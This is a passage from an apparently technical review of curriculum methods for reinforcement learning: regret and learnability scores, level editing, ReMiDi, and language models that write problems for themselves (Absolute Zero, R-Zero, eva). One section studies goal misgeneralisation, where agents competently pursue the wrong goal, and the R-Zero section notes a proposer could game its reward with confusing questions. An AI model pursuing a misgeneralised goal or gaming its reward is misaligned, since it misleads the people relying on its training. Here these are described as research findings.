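A curator can choose only from the levels the generator produces. If a useful level needs ten features, and each appears independently in one random level in ten, only one random level in 10 billion would have them all. Levels that challenge the solver also become rarer as it improves, so the search slows just when the solver needs more complicated levels. Jiang et al. and Parker-Holder et al. both expect random search to fail in large design spaces for this reason.

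Editing can avoid the problem by adding one feature at a time. If an edit has a one in ten chance of adding a missing feature, ACCEL would need about 100 edits to collect all ten. But this works only if every level along the way scores high enough to stay in the store. If a feature is useful only in combination with several others, adding it first doesn't raise the level's score, so ACCEL won't favor levels that have it.

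Editing can also narrow the range of levels. In a small grid with patches of lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a store of 4,000 levels that received no new random levels with a store of 10,000 that kept adding them. In the smaller store, descendants of ten original levels made up a much larger share of the highest-scoring levels, and the solver trained on it did worse in tests. ACCEL also needs a simple starting level. An empty room is an obvious choice for a maze, but in a game like hide-and-seek, the easiest levels for a player may be the more elaborate ones.

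### Imagined levels and ordered edits

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used PLR without a simulator to draw levels from. They recorded a million steps of play for each of seven Procgen games, some by skilled agents and some by poor or random ones. They trained a diffusion model on these recordings to predict the next image of the game after each action, then trained the solver entirely inside this model.

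A level here is a recorded starting image together with the number of steps for which the model continues the game, between 5 and 22. PLR replayed the combinations on which the solver did better than it had predicted. Late in training on CoinRun, it began to choose longer episodes. On new levels of the real games, its solvers scored higher than solvers trained on random imagined episodes in all seven games:

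| Game | Random imagined episodes | PLR's choice |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.55 | 5.61 |

They also beat the best method that learned directly from the recordings by 17 to 48 per cent, depending on the game. Each result comes from three training runs. Unlike an episode in ordinary PLR, an imagined episode may turn out unexpectedly well only because the model wrongly predicted a reward.

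Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, instead changed the order of ACCEL's edits. Their method, PATH, allows only edits that should make a level harder, such as adding one to five blocks. The solver moves to the next level on a path once its average return reaches a set threshold. If the solver doesn't reach the threshold within a certain number of tries, PATH abandons the path and starts another. At first PATH chooses among its current paths at random, but later it favours levels with high positive value loss.

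After 20,000 updates, PATH's solvers had a mean solve rate of 98 per cent on ten difficult hand-made mazes, compared with about 80 per cent for ACCEL and PLR. On 1,000 random mazes the methods differed little, and each solved at least 95 per cent. On 1,000 random walking courses, most of which are too hard for any of the walkers, PATH solved 11 per cent, ACCEL 4 per cent and PLR 2 per cent.

PATH requires a hand-set threshold for mastery and advance knowledge of which changes make a level harder. POET relied on a similar threshold, which ACCEL was designed to avoid. In the mazes, PATH never reached its second phase, so it got its best result there without estimating regret. On the walking courses, where it did switch, the two phases together worked better than either alone.

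## Can regret be measured, and is it the right target?

PAIRED, Robust PLR and ACCEL all look for levels where the solver's regret is high, but none of them can calculate regret, because that would require knowing the best achievable return on every level. They rely on estimates, which may be wrong. Even if the estimates were exact, a teacher could keep returning to levels where the solver has nothing left to learn. There is evidence for both problems.

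### What the usual scores pick out

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the estimates in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal on a map 11 metres square. The robot senses obstacles only through laser range readings. The researchers ran a solver trained with PLR on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over solve rates from 0 to 1. For each level, they calculated maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, the scores that stand in for regret in Robust PLR and ACCEL.

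If a level is solvable and the solver earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, its regret on that level is 1 − p, where p is its solve rate. A good estimate of regret should therefore fall as the solve rate rises. Maximum Monte Carlo instead rose slightly, and it was no higher on levels that the solver solved only some of the time. Positive value loss was a little better at finding those levels, but it was so noisy that it was also high on levels the solver had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the problem is that both scores depend on the solver's predictions of its own return, which a robot that senses only its immediate surroundings can't make well.

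As a result, the methods mostly stored levels the solver could already complete. On average over training, the solver succeeded on 84 to 85 per cent of attempts at the levels in PLR's store and on 94 to 97 per cent of attempts at those in ACCEL's.

### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues replaced these scores with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the solver succeeds. Tzannetos and colleagues had proposed this measure in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023). The solver gets a good example to learn from with probability p, and its solve rate can rise by 1 − p, so the product roughly measures expected improvement. The policy-gradient arithmetic in the first section gives the same formula, because successes occur with probability p and push the policy with strength 1 − p, for an average push of p(1 − p). The product is also the variance of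 the outcome when success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so it measures how inconsistent the solver is.

Learnability and regret rank levels very differently:

| Level | Solve rate | Exact regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rarely solved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Usually solved | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
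| Always solved | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) measures p directly. In JaxNav, it draws 5,000 random levels after every 50 updates and runs the solver on each for 2,000 steps without training it. It keeps the 100 levels with the highest learnability and trains on those until the next draw. In ordinary grid mazes, it draws 25,000 levels and keeps 1,000, and half of the training uses new random levels. The levels SFL selected in JaxNav had an average learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for the levels stored by PLR and ACCEL.

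### Testing solvers on their worst levels

Most earlier experiments tested solvers on a few hand-designed mazes, which show little about a solver's weakest points, the ones minimax regret is supposed to protect against. Rutherford and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 random solvable levels and gave each solver ten attempts at every one. They then reran each solver on the levels where it had done worst, for example the worst 1 per cent. They counted only the second set of attempts, because otherwise a solver that had been unlucky on some levels would look worse than it was.

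In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar average success over the full 10,000 levels, but SFL's solvers did better on their worst levels. In the mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed tests, and SFL again did significantly better on the worst levels. SFL also did better in a grid version of XLand and with four robots sharing a map, where the earlier curricula had failed to beat random levels. On mazes with at most 30 blocks instead of 60, SFL had no advantage.

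One comparison method used 1 − p as its score and drew only solvable levels, which makes the score almost exactly regret. It matched SFL on the worst levels and on a hand-designed test set. This suggests that regret was a good target in JaxNav and that the problem was poor estimates of it. But when Rutherford and colleagues let the same method draw from all levels, it did badly, because an impossible level also has a 1 − p of 1. Most of the difficulty in measuring regret here is therefore in telling an impossible level from one that the solver hasn't learned yet. A path-finding program can do that for a maze, but few tasks have such a check. Learnability doesn't require one, because it gives both kinds of level a score of zero.

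SFL's advantage comes partly from leaving out levels that the solver always or never solves, and partly from how it chooses among the rest. When Rutherford and colleagues chose uniformly among the levels that the solver sometimes solved, they got worse results than with SFL but better results than with the earlier methods. A score that approximated true regret on these levels did about as well as SFL in JaxNav but struggled in the grid version of XLand. Moving the peak of SFL's score from a solve rate of 0.5 to 0.6 helped slightly, and moving it to 0.99 did a lot of harm. Their tests of these settings in JaxNav used only three runs each.

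SFL needs many extra attempts to choose levels. In JaxNav these added little time (training took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR) because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor. On a slow simulator or a physical robot, they could take too long to be practical. SFL also depends on useful levels turning up among those it samples at random.

The formula assumes that an attempt either succeeds or fails. Monette and colleagues extended it to other returns by measuring how much the solver's return on a level varies. They also lowered the scores of levels whose average return was far from the overall average. Variation alone didn't work because it was often high on levels where the solver did very badly. With this version, both SFL and their own method beat the best earlier curriculum on Craftax, the survival game from the POET section. Mitsides and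 colleagues cite the *No Regrets* results as their reason for using learnability in Dreaming in Code.

### A score for promising attempts that fail

SFL did less well in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes like this, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. In a few, the door blocks the only route, and these mazes teach the agent to use the key. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, a 2026 paper by Harry Mead and three colleagues, argues that the older scores also tend to miss such levels. Positive value loss favors levels where the solver does better than it predicted, but on a hard level it usually does worse. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one very good attempt.

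Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, looks for attempts that seemed to be going well and then failed. Suppose that the environment is deterministic and the solver's predictions are correct. If the solver passes through a position from which it can expect a return of 0.6, then 0.6 is achievable on this level, because a policy could repeat the same moves and carry on from there. With V_t as the prediction at step t, this gives a lower limit on regret:

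regret ≥ max over t of (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹r_{t−1} + γᵗV_t) − V₀

The solver's actual predictions can be wrong, so Mead and colleagues work with shorter stretches of the episode. For a stretch of n steps starting at step t, they take the highest value the bracketed expression reaches during the stretch and subtract its value at the end, counting rewards from step t onwards. They average this difference over different lengths n, with an adjustable weight on longer stretches, and then over all starting steps.

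This score and positive value loss rank the two possible outcomes of the previous section's three-step episode in opposite order. The predictions were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and we assume that every stretch runs to the end of the episode. If the solver fails, the highest value is 0.6 and the final one is 0, so the score is 0.6, while positive value loss was 0. If it succeeds and gets 0.9, the final value is also the highest, so the score is 0, while positive value loss was 0.53.

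The new score can wrongly indicate high regret on an impossible level, because a solver that sees a goal behind a sealed wall may predict success and then fail. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero on any level that the solver has never solved. This excludes impossible levels but, like learnability, also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard for the solver.

*TRACED* (2025) also changes the estimate, taking positive value loss and adding the error of a model that predicts how the environment will change. Its theorem shows that the gap between positive value loss and true regret is at most C + L × error, and that adding L × error to the score reduces this maximum to C. But L is normally unknown, so users have to tune the weight on the error, and a smaller maximum gap doesn't guarantee a better estimate on any particular level.

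### Building the level during play

Mead and colleagues also used their score to train a level generator. PAIRED's teacher struggled partly because it got one reward for a whole maze. In Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), the maze starts blank, and the generator fills in squares only when they come into the solver's 5-by-5 view. It chooses a wall, empty floor, the goal, the key or the door for each square, and the solver can't move until every square in view is filled.

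This allows the generator to receive rewards throughout the episode. The regret score is an average over the solver's steps, so the generator's reward for each choice is the part of the score from the steps the solver takes before the next choice. The generator also gets no credit or blame for squares the solver never saw. Since the maze depends on where the solver goes, two solvers taking different routes would get different mazes, and the difference between their returns would no longer estimate regret. DEGen therefore needs a score that uses a single solver, such as maximised negative advantage.

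The table gives the mean solve rates on eight hand-designed mazes, averaged over eight runs. The sizes refer to the training mazes, and MNA stands for maximised negative advantage.

| Method | Ordinary mazes, 13×13 | Key mazes, 13×13 | Key mazes, 17×17 | Key mazes, 21×21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.76 | 0.52 | – | – |
| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | – | – |
| PLR with maximum Monte Carlo | 0.83 | 0.29 | – | – |
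| PLR with positive value loss | 0.75 | 0.03 | – | – |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo | 0.86 | 0.72 | – | – |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Whole maze built first, with MNA | 0.34 | 0.08 | – | – |
| DEGen with MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Changing only the score raised PLR from 0.29 to 0.84 in the small key mazes, which is strong evidence that the older scores had limited its performance. DEGen's advantage over PLR is small at 13×13 and negligible at 17×17. It is large at 21×21, as expected if useful random mazes become rarer with size. The two larger sizes also had half as many updates, so not all of the decline between columns is due to size.

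DEGen depends on the new score as much as on the new way of building levels. With either older score, it did no better than random levels and usually did worse. PAIRED did extremely poorly in the key mazes. Its teacher gets a reward only when the antagonist succeeds, and an antagonist that has never needed a key is unlikely to use one.

Training with DEGen took about 26 hours, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. Mead and colleagues gave every method the same number of updates rather than the same training time, so it's unclear how much of the gap at 21×21 would remain if PLR also trained for 26 hours.

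No score has been best in every environment. The new one, maximised negative advantage, did less well in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. ACCEL solved 51 per cent of the test puzzles with maximum Monte Carlo but only 21 per cent with maximised negative advantage. DEGen solved 49 per cent and SFL 2 per cent. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the others are hard, so a score that favours hard levels may have little to add. ACCEL could also edit levels by adding or removing one box at a time, which makes the curriculum gradual.

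### Regret that no solver can remove

Regret can be a bad target even when it is estimated accurately. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A solver walks up a corridor to a T-junction. The goal is at the left end in one level and at the right end in another, and the solver can't see which level it is in. It earns 1 for finding the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end. The teacher can also set ordinary mazes, where the solver earns at most 0.9 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

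The best achievable return is 1 in each T-maze, because regret compares the solver with a policy made for that level. A solver that guesses averages 0 in both, so its regret is 1. If it favours one side, it does better in one T-maze but worse in the other:

| Solver | Regret, goal on left | Regret, goal on right | Highest regret in ordinary mazes | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left, solves every maze | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
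| Guesses, fails every maze | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Guesses, solves every maze | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No solver can get its worst regret below 1, so the second and third are both minimax regret policies, although one of them can't solve any maze. A teacher that maximises regret would choose each T-maze half the time and never set an ordinary maze. The solver would have nothing left to learn in the T-mazes and couldn't practise anything else. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. PAIRED's success guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires a single policy that succeeds on every solvable level.

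Learnability doesn't obviously solve this problem. A solver that guesses has a solve rate of 0.5 in each T-maze, which gives the T-mazes the highest possible learnability score. That score would fall to zero only if the solver always chose the same side.

Beukman and colleagues instead refine minimax regret in rounds:

1. The teacher and solver play the ordinary minimax regret game. In the example, the teacher settles on the T-mazes and the solver learns to guess.
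2. The solver's behaviour is now fixed in every situation it could encounter on those levels, and the teacher may no longer choose them.
3. They play again on the remaining levels, and the solver changes its behaviour only in new situations. Here it would learn the ordinary mazes.
4. The process repeats until the teacher has used every level.

They call the result a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy. They prove that each round leaves the solver's regret on the earlier levels unchanged and can't increase its worst regret on the rest. The solver may not reach the lowest possible regret on the remaining levels, because some may begin just like a T-maze, and it then has to behave as it did before.

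Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with several level stores. It runs Robust PLR on the first store for a fixed time, then fills the next one with levels that the solver can distinguish from those in the first. It trains the solver only on the parts of an episode that couldn't have happened on an earlier store's levels. ReMiDi uses a few rounds, while the full process could need as many rounds as there are levels.

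Robust PLR used exact regret in the experiments, so poor estimates can't explain its failures. When the teacher could choose between T-mazes and ordinary mazes, Robust PLR trained its solvers almost entirely on T-mazes, and they did worse on unfamiliar mazes than ReMiDi's solvers.

A game with 64 levers shows the effect more clearly. One lever earns 1 point and the others lose 1. The teacher can either reveal the correct lever or hide it, and hiding it multiplies the points by ten. Guessing then averages about −9.7 points against a best possible 10, a regret of about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2. Robust PLR trained almost exclusively on hidden answers, and its solver failed when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's solver guessed equally well when the answer was hidden and always chose correctly when it was visible.

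Beukman and colleagues also trained simulated robots to walk. The teacher could disturb their movements or set an unrelated task in which the robot had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward. The table gives average returns over ten runs when the robots walked undisturbed:

| Robot | Robust PLR | Minimax adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
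| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed all these tasks to contain regret that the solver couldn't remove. They acknowledge that such regret hasn't been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks, because in many of them one policy could do well on every level. They also suggest that inaccurate regret scores made the problem less severe, so it could get worse as the scores improve. ReMiDi has to determine whether a series of observations could have occurred on earlier levels. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their experiments, but in a complicated environment a system would have to learn to estimate it.

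### Can regret expose the wrong goal?

In other cases, a designer needs a teacher that keeps returning to the worst levels. For example, a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to run to the corner instead of to the cheese. If the cheese later moves, the mouse will still find its way skilfully to the corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

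Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes and finding it gives a reward of 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training on random levels could easily end with this policy. But its regret in those rare mazes can be close to 1, and a teacher that maximises regret would set more of them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise this argument as two theorems in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. By the first, if pursuing the wrong goal lowers the agent's return in no more than a share ε of the training levels, then some policies that pursue it completely have an average training return within ε of the best. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not which policy training will find.

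The second theorem is that a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum has an average return within ε of the best on any mixture of levels, however common the rare levels become. The proof is short if the agent can see the whole level. One policy can be optimal on every level, so the minimum worst regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level. If the agent can't see everything, the bound must also include any regret that no policy can remove, as in the T-mazes.

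Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse could learn to look for dishes. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth collecting, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of revealing levels, in which the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, from 0.001 to 10 per cent. They compared domain randomisation with Robust PLR and ACCEL, using either exact regret or an estimate calculated as the best return achieved so far on the level minus the solver's current average.

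Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10 per cent of levels were revealing in the corner and key worlds, or about 1 per cent in the dish world. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1 per cent of levels were revealing, and some needed fewer. ACCEL with exact regret remained robust in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. Robust PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods.

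In the key world, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so the estimate of the achievable return is too low and the revealing levels appear to have low regret. ACCEL then filled its store with variations on the wrong levels. Using exact regret fixed this, so the problem was the estimate and not the choice of regret as the target.

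A method also can't use levels it never finds. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the original distribution contained no revealing levels.

All of this assumes the reward is correct in the rare levels. If the designer mistakenly rewarded the corner there too, the agent has no regret for going to it, so searching for regret won't reveal the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, the reward may be wrong in such unusual cases.

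They didn't test learnability, but its formula suggests that it would miss this kind of failure. Once a mouse always runs to the corner, it almost never solves mazes where the cheese is far from its route. Those mazes therefore have near-zero learnability, even though their exact regret is near its maximum. Learnability favours tasks the solver can improve at now, so it works well for choosing practice tasks but poorly for finding confident mistakes.

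### Does training reach the target?

The theorem about the right goal applies only to a solver that has come close to minimax regret. PAIRED's theory never showed that training gets there, but Monette and colleagues proved that a version of their method, NCC, converges. Its teacher adjusts the probability yᵢ of each level i on its list to maximise

Σ yᵢ × regretᵢ − α Σ yᵢ log yᵢ

where α sets the size of the bonus for variety. Without the bonus, the teacher's best choice is to put all its probability on the level with the highest regret. If two levels have regrets of 0.50 and 0.49, a tiny improvement by the solver on the first makes the teacher switch entirely to the second. With α = 0.05, the best probabilities are 55 and 45 per cent, and they change smoothly as the solver learns. The proof also requires the teacher to learn much faster than the solver, so that the solver is always training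 against something close to the teacher's best response.

However, the guarantee covers only the best version of the solver reached during training, which may not be the last. As the required precision increases, halving the remaining error can take up to 16 times as many updates. The guarantee also requires that the solver keep a minimum probability of trying every action and that the list of levels stay fixed. The score must be either regret or the solver's negative return, because the proof applies to a game in which the teacher gains what the solver loses. Learnability doesn't qualify, because the solver isn't trying to make its results consistent.

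Monette and colleagues dropped several of these conditions in their main experiments because the results were better without them. They used PPO, usually replaced low-scoring levels with new ones, and tried other scores. The experiments therefore test a method that the theory inspired but does not cover.

In grid mazes, where they could calculate exact regret, they repeated the test on each solver's worst levels. Their method with exact regret did far better than anything else, including SFL and their own method with learnability. In the grid version of XLand, where exact regret wasn't available, their method clearly beat earlier ones only when it used learnability, not when it used positive value loss in place of regret.

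## How are language models rewarded for writing problems for themselves?

When each attempt at a task either succeeds or fails, most of the scores in the previous section depend only on the solve rate. Mathematics and programming problems work this way, and researchers now apply the same ideas to language models that write such problems for themselves. The proposer writes a problem as text, and the solver writes several answers, often eight or ten. The share of correct answers gives an estimate s of the true solve rate p. The solver then usually trains with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. As with the mazes in the first section, the solver learns nothing from a problem if its answers are all right or all wrong.

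Written problems pose two difficulties that mazes don't. Any arrangement of walls is at least a maze, but a written problem may contradict itself or leave out a number the solver needs. It also comes without a trusted answer. Some systems get the answer from a verifier, such as a program that runs code or checks proofs, while others take a vote among the solver's own answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) calls rewards based on a verifier "grounded" and rewards based on the solver's agreement with itself "intrinsic".

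### Programs that supply the answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have one model play both roles, with a different prompt for each. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input. Python runs the program and returns the output. Hiding one of these three parts gives one of three kinds of task:

| Task | The solver sees | The solver supplies | Python accepts the answer if |
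|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | it equals the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input | the program turns it into that output |
| Induction | Half of a set of inputs and outputs, and a short description | A program | it gives the right outputs, including those the solver hasn't seen |

Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number and the input is 47, so the output is 11. In deduction, the solver has to work out the 11. In abduction, it has to find a number whose digits add up to 11, and 29 is as good an answer as 47. In induction, it might see that 47 gives 11 and 30 gives 3, and has to write the program itself. (For these tasks the proposer takes a program from an earlier task and adds only the inputs and the description.)

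Abduction is much like Alice and Bob's repeat game, except that the solver has to reproduce an output instead of a state. In both cases, running the task forwards guarantees that it has a solution.

Python also screens the tasks. A program has to run without errors, return something, avoid certain packages that could do damage, and give the same output when run twice. Training starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the proposer's prompt contains several earlier tasks and a request for a different one.

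The proposer's reward for a valid task is

1 − s if 0 < s < 1

0 if s = 0 or s = 1

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, but it is closer to regret, which is 1 − p on a solvable task, than to the p(1 − p) of the previous section. Rutherford and colleagues could use regret as a score only when they knew which levels were solvable, but here a single right answer among the samples shows that the solver can do the task.

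The main experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, a general one and one specialised in code. The table gives average scores on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks, with the most relevant competitors that started from the same models:

| Training | Curated problems | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, no further training | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
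| Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 (mathematics) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Code model, no further training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder | 22,000 (code) | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their code model scored 50.4, above the best earlier result, Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48.6, but the two started from different models. When both methods started from the general model, training on curated problems worked better than Absolute Zero. The same was true of Meta's Llama 3.1, which rose from 16.0 to 19.2 with Absolute Zero and to 20.5 with curated mathematics problems. The most striking result is how much practice on code helped with mathematics, which the training tasks never covered directly. Larger code models also gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion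 and 13.2 with 14 billion.

The proposer's reward seems to account for only a small part of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general model's overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4, losing 1.4 of the 7 points it had gained. Leaving the earlier tasks out of the proposer's prompt lowered the score by 3 points, and using only deduction tasks lowered it by 3.5. Variety in the tasks apparently mattered more than rewarding the proposer for the right difficulty.

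### Letting the solver vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them, and trains the two in turn. Most mathematics problems don't come with a program that computes the answer, so *R-Zero* treats the solver's most common answer to each question as correct.

The challenger trains first, while the solver stays fixed. The solver gives ten answers to each question, and p̂ is the share that match the commonest one. The challenger's reward is

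max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2| − c)

where c is the share of the current batch made up of similarly worded questions, including this one. If five of the ten answers agree and a quarter of the batch is similar, the reward is 0.75.

The challenger then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers agree, labels each with the most common answer, and trains the solver to give that answer.

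The vote can be wrong. Suppose the solver answers 14 five times, 12 three times and something else twice. If the right answer is 12, the solve rate is only 0.3, but the challenger is rewarded as if it were 0.5 and the solver learns to answer 14. An ambiguous question can split the answers in the same way. The filter removes some bad questions, since widely scattered answers often mean that a question makes no sense. Huang and colleagues compared the labels for 200 questions from each of three rounds with GPT-4o's answers. The labels matched 79 per cent of the time in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third.

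The solvers still improved. These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, where OctoThinker is a further-trained version of Llama:

| Starting model | Before training | Untrained challenger | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 48.6 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
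| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 38.5 |

(The paper's abstract gives a gain of 6.49 points for the smallest Qwen model, but the scores in its table imply 7.36. The lower figure matches an earlier set of results on the project page for *R-Zero*.)

The comparison with Absolute Zero favours R-Zero, which practised on mathematics questions while Absolute Zero practised on code. On general reasoning benchmarks, the two scored nearly the same with the larger Qwen model, but Absolute Zero did clearly better with the smaller OctoThinker, scoring 16.0 to R-Zero's 11.1.

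Training the proposer seems to have mattered more in R-Zero than in Absolute Zero. In the earlier results, the smaller Qwen solver scored 44.4 with an untrained challenger and 48.1 after one round with a trained challenger. Two more rounds added only another point. A solver trained on human-labelled problems averaged 50.6 across the seven benchmarks, slightly better than R-Zero's solver, and a solver trained on both kinds of problem reached 51.0.

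Huang and colleagues also tried having one model play both roles, as in Absolute Zero. Its score peaked at 47.3 after the first round, compared with 49.1 after the third for separate models, and its votes were less accurate. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero is partly protected from this because Python determines the answers.

### How the rewards rank the same problems

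Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each problem. The rewards for different solve rates are:

| Proposer's reward | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax adversary, 1 − s | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| R-Zero, without the penalty for repetition | – | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Learnability, s(1 − s) | 0 | 0.109 | 0.25 | 0.109 | 0 |

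The row for R-Zero is based on the assumption that the most common answer is right. At a solve rate of 0, all the answers are wrong, and the reward depends on how many of them match. The challenger gets 0 if all eight are the same and 1 if exactly four are.

Given a problem that the solver gets right once and another that it gets right four times, Absolute Zero favours the first, while R-Zero and learnability favour the second. R-Zero also treats solve rates of 1/8 and 7/8 as equally good, although Absolute Zero gives the harder problem seven times the reward. (Comparing sizes between rows means little, because the learning rules rescale the rewards.)

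Chance makes Absolute Zero's preference for hard problems weaker than the table suggests. If the true solve rate is 1/8, the solver fails all eight attempts about a third of the time, and the proposer gets nothing. With n attempts, the average reward is

1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 8, the average reward is 0.53 when p is 1/8 and 0.50 when p is 1/2, so the two problems get almost the same reward. The average reward is highest at a solve rate of about 0.26. More attempts favor harder problems. With 16 attempts, the best solve rate is about 0.17.

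R-Zero couldn't simply adopt Absolute Zero's rule, because the challenger would do best by writing questions so confusing that the solver never gave the same answer twice. If the solver gave eight different answers, p̂ would be 1/8 and the reward 0.875. Rewarding rare success makes sense only when something outside the solver can confirm it. Labeling by vote assumes that the solver is usually right when its answers agree, and aiming for half of them to agree is a compromise between difficulty and trustworthy labels.

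### Evolving prompts by estimated regret

Many chatbot requests have no single right answer, so developers often train for them with a reward model, a network that scores responses by how likely people are to prefer them. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduced eva (Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play), which adapts the prompts as well as the responses.

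For each prompt, the solver writes several responses and the reward model scores them. The creator, eva's proposer, estimates regret from the gap between the best score and either the average or the worst. If the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the best is 0.3 above the average and 0.6 above the worst. Ye and colleagues use the average when the solver generates responses during training and the worst when it trains on responses collected beforehand. The creator samples prompts with probability proportional to the gap and rewrites them to be more demanding or more varied. The creator is not trained on the results, so eva resembles ACCEL's editing more than PAIRED's trained teacher.

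If responses could only be right or wrong, the gap between the best and average scores would equal Absolute Zero's reward. The gap between the best and worst scores would be 1 for every problem with both right and wrong responses, so, like Goal GAN's band, it would treat solve rates of 1/8 and 7/8 the same.

Ye and colleagues started with Google's Gemma 2 model, which has 9 billion parameters, and 10,000 mostly human-written prompts. After one round of ordinary training, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, was 51.6 per cent. The second round depended on the prompts:

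| Prompts in the second round | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Chosen by best minus worst, then rewritten (eva) | 60.1% |
| Chosen by best minus average, then rewritten | 60.0% |
| Chosen at random, then rewritten | 57.5% |
| Chosen by the variance of the scores, then rewritten | 54.8% |
| Chosen by best minus worst, not rewritten | 55.3% |
| New human-written prompts | 59.8% |

Rewriting random prompts gave 5.9 of the 8.5 points that eva gained. Choosing the prompts by estimated regret added the other 2.6, or 13 requests out of 500, which is small enough to be partly luck. In this experiment eva did about as well as collecting new prompts from people, and it did better than that with three other training methods.

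The estimate assumes that the reward model is accurate and that the solver's best response is close to the best possible. A prompt may get a high score only because the reward model rates similar responses inconsistently. Ye and colleagues found that eva's gains grew with the quality of the reward model, and they acknowledge that the reward model may need retraining as the prompts move away from those it was built for.

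### Theorems with a proof checker

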